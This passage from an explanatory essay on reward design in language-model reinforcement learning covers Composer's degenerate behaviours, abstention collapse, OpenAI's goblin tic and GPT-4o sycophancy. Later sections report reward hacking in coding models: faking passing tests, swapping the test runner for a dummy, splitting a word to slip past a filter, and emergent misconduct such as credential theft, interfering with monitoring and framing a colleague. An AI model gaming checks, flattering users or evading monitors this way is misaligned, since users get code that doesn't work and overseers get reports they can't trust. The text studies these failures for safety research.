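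*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar problem in Composer, a commercial coding model that the software company Cursor trains on users' reactions. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since code it didn't write could not lower its reward. Its editing rate fell sharply until the developers changed the reward. They had also been discarding examples with broken tool calls, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples.

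A penalty for wrong answers can push a model into refusing every question. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse the scoring from the previous section, which gives 1 for a correct answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They prove that a model can stop answering even the questions it knows if answering every question loses reward on average and the model uses a shared mechanism to decide whether to answer different questions. Through that shared mechanism, losses on hard questions suppress answers to easy ones.

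Designers often add a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, but it does little to pull the model back once it refuses almost every question. Che and colleagues show that the effects of the penalty and the reward are both multiplied by a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. As the model nears total refusal, the average reward rises from a negative value towards 0, which looks like progress. In their test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve.

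The group comparison can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size, as it did with the abstention reward in the previous section. A penalty of 4.5 should set the confidence threshold at 82%, but when groups rarely contain more than one answer, training proceeds as if the threshold were 50%. The same can happen to any penalty divided by its own standard deviation within the group.

### Penalising inaction itself

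Several other systems break the rule against penalising omissions and seem to benefit. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalise every step that returns an observation the agent has already seen in that episode. They trained a small model with and without the penalty on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. After 100 training steps, the success rate was 57.8% with the penalty and 39.1% without. The share of actions whose preconditions were met rose from 68.0% to 82.4%.

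In this game, an impossible action always returns the message "Nothing happens." The first such failure therefore brings no penalty, but every later one does because it repeats an observation. An agent that stands still also sees the same observations again, so it is penalized too.

A penalty of a fortieth of the success reward worked, but a tenth made training unstable and a hundredth had no effect. Over a 50-step episode, these penalties add up to at most 1.25, 5 and 0.5 times the success reward, respectively. Dupty and colleagues ran each setting of the main comparison only once, so the exact gains are uncertain.

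*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) penalises inaction more directly. Its rules give only penalties, including for commands that do nothing, such as a timed pause, and for intermediate steps with no action. In *My FAULT* (2026), the share of valid but useless actions fell from 3.0% to 1.7% during training with penalties on individual steps and rose from 2.6% to 3.8% under ordinary group-relative training, although each figure comes from one run.

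The rule about omissions therefore looks too strict. A penalty for forbidden actions makes inaction attractive, but a small penalty for useless steps can offset that, and a program can check for both forbidden actions and useless steps.

### When credits and demonstrations are needed

In RLVP's ablation, removing the credit for compliant actions made learning slower and less stable, but Shen's agents learned to comply without any such credit. A simple example suggests how both results are possible. Suppose an agent can test a change and submit it, submit it untested, or never submit. With only a penalty for untested submissions, submitting a tested change and never submitting both score 0. A credit for testing breaks the tie. A reward for finishing the task also breaks it if the agent finishes often enough to receive the reward, so the credit should matter most when success is rare.

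Elkoussy and Perez reward compliance instead of penalising violations, but under group-relative training the difference is smaller than it seems. Their compliance score is:

C = 1 − (weight of broken rules) / (weight of all rules)

All attempts in a group face the same rules, so the constant 1 in the score cancels when training subtracts the group's average, leaving a penalty for each broken rule. Some rules require particular tool calls, so an agent that does nothing scores badly. Training with this score, together with rewards for correct answers and for matching a reference solution, raised accuracy by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5 points on new task patterns. In these tasks, the right procedure produces the right answer, so compliance and success support each other more than they would if the rule did not affect the outcome.

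Rewards cannot reinforce an action that the agent never tries. RLVP describes a task in which the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions stated the rule, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes. When training followed a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on every new example.

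*Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) starts its vulnerability-detection training with demonstrations for the same reason. If the model never calls a tool, the group comparison has no investigations to reinforce. Shen's agents needed no demonstrations, probably because the untrained model already completed 72.9% of attempts without a violation.

The last requirement is that the agent cannot fake compliance. RLVP's developers tested this by replacing the rule engine with the model's own judgement. On customer-service tasks, the model caught every violation, and 94% of the violations it reported were real. When trained on this judgement, however, the model still committed about 0.94 violations per episode and completed no tasks successfully. Keeping the judging model fixed during training made no difference, so the developers blamed the 6% of reported violations that were false alarms.

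The rule engine did better, with 0.38 violations per episode and a success rate of 0.33. The standard deviation of its success rate across three runs was 0.47, which is what one fully successful run and two with no successes would give. The developers nevertheless describe it as decisive in every run.

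## A style reward that spread through ChatGPT

A program can check whether an agent read a file before overwriting it, but not whether a reply has a playful tone. Developers usually have another model score replies for qualities like tone, and nobody writes down which features raise the score. One reward for tone led OpenAI's models to talk about goblins.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a ChatGPT feature that let users choose a personality. One option, "Nerdy", added a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) telling the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". A training reward for replies that fitted this personality turned out to also favour metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

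### How OpenAI found the reward

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. It hasn't published the absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare.

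The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where mentions of the creatures were coming from. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in all other responses.

The system prompt explains part of this, since it asks for playful language. To find out whether training added to the effect, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

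That figure doesn't show how strong the preference was, but a weak one may have been enough. Suppose four replies are equally good, but one gets a bonus for mentioning a goblin. Under group-relative training, the size of the bonus cancels out, as it could with the abstention reward, so that reply gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the bonus is 1 or 0.01. Real replies differ in other ways, which would partly hide a small bonus, and OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used. Still, the effect of a mostly consistent preference adds up over many groups.

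### How the habit reached other conversations

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. During training, the rate of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the behaviour had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

Reusing the model's own outputs can then reinforce the habit. Developers often use replies written during reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. If some of those replies mention goblins, the next round of training directly trains the model to use the word. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics too, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

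OpenAI measured how often creature words appeared, their concentration in Nerdy, the reward's preference for them, the parallel rise in the two rates, and their presence in the fine-tuning data. It inferred that the reward caused the rise and that the habit spread through transfer and reuse. The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI hasn't published an ablation in which it trained the same model without the Nerdy reward. The two rates would also have risen together if another part of training had favoured creature words everywhere.

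Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned small open models on replies that all mentioned goblins, using the same system prompt throughout, and then counted mentions of goblins under other prompts. The fine-tuning was supervised and used no reward, so the experiment did not test how a reward creates a habit.

| Prompt used in training | Goblin rate under that prompt | Goblin rate under other prompts |
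|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen3-4B) | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Llama 3.1 8B) | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Three other prompts, average | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt first, then the same three | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In the last row, the first stage alone produced goblins in 46.4% of replies under other prompts, so the second stage accounts for only part of the 68.0%.

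Zhao and colleagues suggest that the habit spreads because a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that leaves the model close to this default would change the persona itself, and so the model's behaviour under other prompts. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their values with no system prompt. Habits learned under more distant prompts tended to stay more confined to those prompts, with average correlations between distance and confinement of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

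One of their prompts was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. A habit trained under that prompt was mostly confined to it, with a goblin rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts. A habit trained under a nerdy prompt therefore doesn't always spread by itself, which makes the reuse of outputs look more important. If replies with goblins enter the training data for ordinary conversations, they change the default behaviour directly. But brief fine-tuning of a small model may differ from long reinforcement learning of a large one, so the result doesn't rule out the direct transfer that OpenAI describes.

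Zhao and colleagues also largely confined the habit to the training prompt by penalising changes to the model's responses when it had no system prompt. For models trained under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% for Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% for Llama. The rate under the training prompt rose slightly. A similar penalty could matter for more harmful habits, since models that learn to cheat on coding tests can go on to other misconduct.

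### Why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. Creature mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped when the personality disappeared, as expected, since two-thirds of them came from it.

GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. By then the habit clearly didn't depend on the Nerdy prompt.

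*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* offers some outside evidence. It quotes Arena, a site where people compare models, which saw creature words increase across GPT models in its own traffic. The post also describes about an hour of failed attempts to get a goblin out of the GPT models in simple one-message chats, so a habit that is obvious in aggregate can still be hard to reproduce in a short test.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 in Codex an instruction not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. The instruction suppresses the words but does not change the trained policy. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

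### Bonuses that nobody listed

Anyone can read the eight terms in GT Sophy's reward function and work out what each event is worth. A learned reward has no such list. Developers usually train a reward model, a neural network that gives each reply a score, on pairs of replies in which people have marked the one they prefer. The standard method assumes that the probability of preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores:

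P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose people choose the reply with a certain feature 55% of the time when two replies are otherwise alike. A reward model fitted to these choices scores that reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, a bonus that no designer wrote. People may have liked the feature only in moderation, but the reward model can add the bonus every time the feature appears, so training favours replies that collect as many such bonuses as possible.

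OpenAI hasn't said whether the Nerdy reward came from a model trained on preferences or from a language model following a description of the personality. Either kind of model could reward creature words without anyone having listed them.

Length is the most common example, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Reward models learn patterns of length and style from people's preferences, and language models then learn to pad their text with repetition, complex formatting and empty phrases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looked for unlisted bonuses in 50 pairs of replies scored by one reward model and identified six likely ones, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language.

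It is less clear how many of current chatbots' verbal habits come from rewards. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) consider preference training a plausible cause of habitual agreement, but they found few comparable measurements of the newest models. Users' complaints aren't enough to identify the cause either.

### Thumbs-up as a reward

A year before the goblin investigation, a change in rewards caused OpenAI a more serious problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

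OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and a thumbs-up earns the reward whatever the user's reason for giving it.

The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

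Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores an honest reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering reply 0.15 higher. The honest reply's total is still 0.25 higher with one new signal and 0.10 higher with two, but with all three, the flattering reply's total is 0.05 higher. Testing each signal separately would reveal no problem, because the flattering reply scores higher only when all three are added.

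OpenAI has published no measurements that separate the effects of the changes, so how much the thumbs signal contributed is uncertain. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Research on people's preferences makes that explanation plausible. Wu and colleagues cite a study in *Science* in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. In the theoretical analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), stronger optimisation increases sycophancy if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring replies a model already writes.

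OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the results shared some of the new reward's bias. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. It later decided to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the metrics look good.

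### Adding penalties as habits appear

A designer can't write a penalty in advance for a bonus nobody knows about. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, therefore look for the bonuses during training. Their method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model's score and subtracts 0.5 for each penalty that a reply triggers:

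reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 groups, along with their scores. It looks for flaws in the replies that scored above their group's average and proposes penalties for those flaws. A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two groups, and a second check discards it if an existing penalty already covers the same behaviour. Each round adds at most one penalty. A smaller model then checks every new reply against the active penalties. The system retires a penalty after a training step in which no reply triggers it.

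Baldo and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters on two tasks, writing a counsellor's next reply and writing short stories. The reward model for counselling had learned from psychologists' preferences. Separate benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories, measured quality:

| Task | Training reward | Reward model's score late in training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 |
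|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. Models trained with penalties scored lower on the reward model and higher on the benchmarks. Language models also scored the benchmarks, and the main judge was the model that proposed the penalties, but two other judges agreed with it on the counselling results.

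Without a penalty, the habits spread widely. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. By the end, more than 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 patterns that Dynalize had found in its own run. The replies averaged more than four of these patterns each, compared with fewer than two for the penalised model.

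Some habits even appeared in text that the reward model didn't score. The story prompts came from the online forum r/WritingPrompts, and the share of the model's private reasoning that mentioned the forum rose from 1% to 59%.

Three common patterns in counselling persisted at low rates until the end of the penalised run:

- telling patients what they had realised before they said so
- asking several questions at once
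- opening with filler such as "Okay, so"

By the formula above, if one reply scores 0.5 higher than another, people would choose it 62% of the time. A pattern that adds more than 0.5 still raises the score after the penalty, which may be why these patterns survived.

Five rarer patterns disappeared within a few steps of being penalised. They included inserting dashes between nearly every clause, reassuring patients that an exercise wouldn't be a burden, and explaining at length why a technique works. Earlier penalties may have contributed, because several already covered unrequested explanations.

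A pattern may still return after its penalty is retired. A pattern that occurs in one of every thousand replies will be absent from a batch of 512 about 60% of the time. In the story task, Dynalize added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and again at step 45.

The method can only find a habit after it has become fairly common. A pattern in 10% of replies has about an 84% chance of appearing at least twice among the 32 that the proposer reads, while a pattern in 1% has about a 4% chance. "Okay" spread in the penalised run too, until a penalty explicitly covered it. That kind of penalty is also rather imprecise. Only constant use of "Okay" is a problem, but the judge is given a single reply with its conversation, so it can't measure how often the model uses the word elsewhere.

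Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs in which a good reply without the patterns was preferred to a reply that had at least one, and retrained the model. Its accuracy on held-out preferences barely changed, rising from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a new counsellor using only this model's scores, the benchmark score again rose and then fell.

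With the new reward model, Dynalize found mostly different patterns. The original had rewarded long-winded replies, and one of the first new penalties was for replies that were far too short, such as a final message of just "Night."

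## Coding models that learn to cheat tests

Models can earn unintended rewards on coding tasks even when no reward model is involved. A developer runs the model's program against a set of tests and gives a reward if it passes. But a program can pass without solving the problem, for example by stopping with a success signal before any test runs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the private reasoning of OpenAI models that decided to cheat in this way during training. One wrote, "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

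In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on what else a model learns when cheating is rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated. They made sure the model knew some ways to cheat, either by putting hints in the system prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents, which are invented articles and papers that describe the cheats.

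The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to coding. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to behave well and undermined safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others. Betley and colleagues had reported it earlier in 2025, after fine-tuning models to write insecure code without disclosing it.

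MacDiarmid and colleagues then kept the tasks and rewards the same but changed the system prompt to describe the shortcuts as acceptable. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to wider misconduct.

### One reward, two instructions

Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated this comparison in *Shallow Beliefs* with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and 103 coding problems. They altered the tests so that the expected answers were wrong, which meant that correct programs failed and only cheating could earn the reward. The system prompt mentioned two shortcuts: ending the program early, and recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers.

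They used group-relative training for 24 steps and repeated each version four or five times. They averaged ten scores to measure misconduct elsewhere. Eight came from conversations in which another model tried to draw out bad behaviour, such as deceiving a user. The other two came from office scenarios in which the model could interfere with plans to monitor it, or frame a colleague for an offence to expand its role.

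| Training | Cheating at the end | Misconduct score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts work | About 100% | 0.25 to 0.36 across runs |
| Shortcuts work, and the prompt calls them acceptable | Learned to cheat | Close to models that never cheated |
| Documents approving of cheating, then shortcuts work | About 100% | 0.37 to 0.55 across runs |

One of the added instructions read, in part, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." This technique is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) define it as changing the training prompts to ask explicitly for the behaviour the developer does not want the model to learn.

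The way training updates a model suggests how one sentence can matter so much. For a prompt x and an answer y with advantage A, the basic update to the network's weights θ is:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

The reward affects only A, which determines how much training raises or lowers the answer's probability. A cheat that passes the tests earns the same reward under both instructions. But the instruction is part of x, so without permission the model becomes more likely to cheat a user who presumably wanted working code, while with permission it becomes more likely to do something the user has allowed. The same weights produce the model's answers to every other prompt, so either change can affect its behaviour elsewhere.

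The reward also cannot distinguish between two policies that cheat equally often in training and differ only outside it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a simpler case, in which an agent was trained on levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run to the right, which earned the same reward in training as looking for the coin.

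Permission also speeds up cheating, but an early start is evidently not enough to prevent the spread of misconduct. The models trained on approving documents also began cheating early, mostly within 10 to 15 steps, and they ended up with the highest misconduct scores. Starting early also doesn't mean that inoculated models spend less of their training learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny point out that each run goes through roughly one transition's worth of such learning, whenever the transition happens, because once every answer in a group cheats successfully, the rewards are equal and the model stops changing.

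So the reward accounts for the cheating in these experiments, but not for the difference in behaviour elsewhere.

### Why cheating might spread

Jose and Stastny, like MacDiarmid and colleagues, trace the spread of bad behaviour to associations that a model forms before reinforcement learning. The model has read text that links cheating with other bad behaviour, so training it to cheat also leads it to misbehave in other ways. An instruction that permits the shortcut breaks this link, because taking the shortcut is then compatible with being a well-behaved assistant.

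Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could break the link between reward hacking and misalignment in advance. They wrote about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. By every direct measure, the documents worked. The model trained on them spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link they were supposed to break.

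A second set of 19,000 documents had the intended effect. They described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, which the original model did not associate with cheating. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning alone had much effect on the model's ethical answers, but together they made it give clearly more answers based on consequences. This is good evidence that the same reward can teach a model different things depending on what it has read, although the evidence comes from one model and one set of tasks.

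*Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, a forum post, offers a related account, arguing that the model infers from its training what role it is supposed to play, rather than simply having its weights corrupted. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both predict that changing the apparent meaning of the cheating will change how far it spreads.

Another possibility is that the model learns to pursue whatever a grader will reward. It should then misbehave only when misconduct would raise its score. A later Anthropic experiment fits this explanation better. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model, about the size of Anthropic's Opus models, on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable.

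In simulated security tests, this model left the area it was allowed to work in, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward. Its reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader. Where there was no clear grader, or no misconduct would earn a high reward, it appeared aligned, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage.

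The starting version of the model never carried out an unauthorised attack. This makes reward hacking a plausible cause of the trained version's attacks, as Qi and colleagues conclude, but the trained version had also been through a great deal of other reinforcement learning. A better control would be to train the same starting version for as long on the same tasks with the loopholes closed.

### Replications with weaker effects

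Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), did include that control in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families on programming-contest problems, with a reward of 4 for passing the tests and 1 for putting the reasoning in the right format. In the version with hints, the prompt described three shortcuts and told the model not to use them. The models learned to use them anyway under most settings.

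They found cheating consistently, but not its spread. These are some of the runs with the most misconduct:

| Model and source of the shortcuts | Framed a colleague | Interfered with monitoring | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, hints | 18% | 1% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 32B, hints | 27% | 7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, hints | 4% | 18% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
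| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The effect was narrower than the averages suggest. In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, the scenario about framing a colleague contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 points. In the second run, which differed only in its random seed, the rate in that scenario was 26 points lower.

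With hints, most models misbehaved more in these two scenarios than controls trained identically on tasks with the loopholes closed, but GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed. With documents, Olmo 32B's average was significantly above its control's. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker because its control had also drifted slightly towards misconduct. The documents alone raised the rate for Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, so part of the final rate may not have come from cheating.

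Golechha and colleagues also tried six instructions on Olmo 7B, including ones that permitted, requested or forbade the shortcuts. The model learned to cheat under all six, and did so soonest when asked to cheat. The permissive instructions brought no clear benefit, and the runs that used them had the highest rates of misconduct in the two office scenarios. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's result, because Golechha and colleagues ran each instruction once. The runs also penalised departures from the original model, and the team later found less misconduct to prevent under that setting.

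A third team found that learning to cheat led to almost no wider misconduct. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide variety of hackable coding environments, without describing the shortcuts in prompts or documents. The models discovered cheats themselves and used some of them in new environments. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests of wider misconduct, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring scenario, as it had before training.

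If learning to cheat leads to wider misconduct because cheating means disobeying, a stricter prohibition should make that misconduct worse. Yudelson and Ivanov tested this on a model that had already learned to cheat, telling it that cheating was profoundly unsafe and that it must never consider it. Cheating fell briefly, then recovered because it was still rewarded. After about 50 steps, the wider misconduct had not changed, and the prohibition never appeared in the model's reasoning.

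The researchers think their models learned a set of tricks for software tasks rather than a general drive to cheat. When an unfamiliar environment had a less obvious loophole, the models often tried one idea and gave up. Both models can still become broadly misaligned, since supervised training on insecure code made them so.

The lack of documents and hints may also explain the result. Anthropic's documents presented several tricks under one name, which may have led the model to treat cheating as a character trait. A model that discovers the tricks one at a time would be less likely to connect them. But the experiments also differ in model, variety of tasks and amount of training, so this explanation is still a guess. A reader commented on Yudelson and Ivanov's post that several earlier attempts to produce such misalignment had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published results overstate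 how often it happens.

### What the remedies fix

Closing the loopholes removes the reward for cheating. This worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues and for Jose and Stastny, but finding every loophole is difficult. Yudelson and Ivanov built one environment with many tests that a model could not overwrite or answer from a list, and they expected cheating there to take real reasoning. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always reported success. Kimi got past a filter against cheating by writing a forbidden word in two halves.

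A developer can instead leave the loophole open and penalise any cheating that a monitor detects. Suppose passing earns 1, a cheat always passes, an honest attempt passes with probability p, and the monitor catches a cheat with probability d and subtracts L. A cheat then earns 1 − dL on average, so honest work is better when:

d > (1 − p)/L

If the model solves a problem one time in ten and the penalty for being flagged is 2, the monitor must catch 45% of cheats to remove the incentive to cheat. A penalty of 9 lowers this to 10% but makes false alarms more harmful. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts, honest attempts receive an average reward of 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, and the model does better by submitting nothing.

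The formula also wrongly treats d as fixed. A cheat that the monitor misses earns the full reward whatever the size of L, so training favours kinds of cheating that the monitor can't detect. Sony's rules about blame for collisions failed in much the same way.

After further training on human preferences with ordinary chat prompts, the model in Anthropic's experiment behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. Training on a more diverse set of prompts worked better. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide such behaviour until something in the context triggers it. This is a problem for testers because a misaligned model can look aligned in most ordinary evaluations, as Qi and colleagues' model did.

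Changing the instruction takes almost no effort, and in two of the three experiments that tested it, the wider misconduct largely disappeared. It doesn't stop the cheating itself, so a customer may still receive code that passes its tests but doesn't work. It also requires the developer to anticipate the behaviour and control the training prompts, so Jose and Stastny looked for a substitute in documents. Qi and colleagues recommend using it as a backup for cheating that gets past attempts to find loopholes and monitor training.

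### Cheating learned from a teammate

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty.

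These experiments did not use rewards to change the models' weights. The text the models were given could still nearly triple the rate of cheating, whatever they had learned in their original training. A penalty's success on an agent working alone may therefore poorly predict how that agent will behave in a team.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

The latest public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 to record how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The scenarios go beyond software tests. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting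 it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The differences between the Google models are nearly as striking as those between companies, and far too large to be noise. The gap between the two OpenAI models probably isn't meaningful.

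Better rewards may not explain the low rates, because the models also differ in size, training data, system prompts and learning algorithms, and Gray Swan did not retrain any of them with a different reward. Some models may also detect that they are being tested. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* raises that possibility for an older set of models. Some of those models cheated on more than half of the tasks where cheating required serious harm, and others on fewer than a tenth.

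UK AISI uses a language model to search its test records for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A low rate could therefore mean that a model has learned to cheat less, or only that it has learned to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

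## What a sum of reward terms cannot express

Most of the reward functions described so far add up several terms, and designers tune them by changing the weights. For some goals, no choice of weights works. Suppose a delivery robot has three possible policies, and the designer gives speed a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w:

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 10w |
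| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Safe | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |

The compromise beats the fast policy only when w is below 0.4 and beats the safe policy only when w is above 0.6, so it is never the best of the three. As the designer raises w, the robot switches directly from the safe policy to the fast one at 0.5.

If the compromise scored 6 on both measures, it would be best for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. If it scored 5.1, that range would shrink to between 0.49 and 0.51, and a designer could easily miss it.

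All three policies are on the Pareto front, meaning that none can be improved on one objective without losing on another. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that a policy where this front curves inwards, as it does at (4, 4), never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights.

Weighted sums are better at producing extreme behaviours. The aggressive and timid racing agents in the Gran Turismo section each had one weight at or near zero, probably because the experts' rankings favoured the two ends of the scale.

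### Choosing between extremes at random

The robot could also flip a coin before each delivery to choose between the fast policy and the safe one. Its average score is then (5, 5), which beats the compromise on both measures. The coin is the better choice for a designer who cares only about averages over thousands of deliveries.

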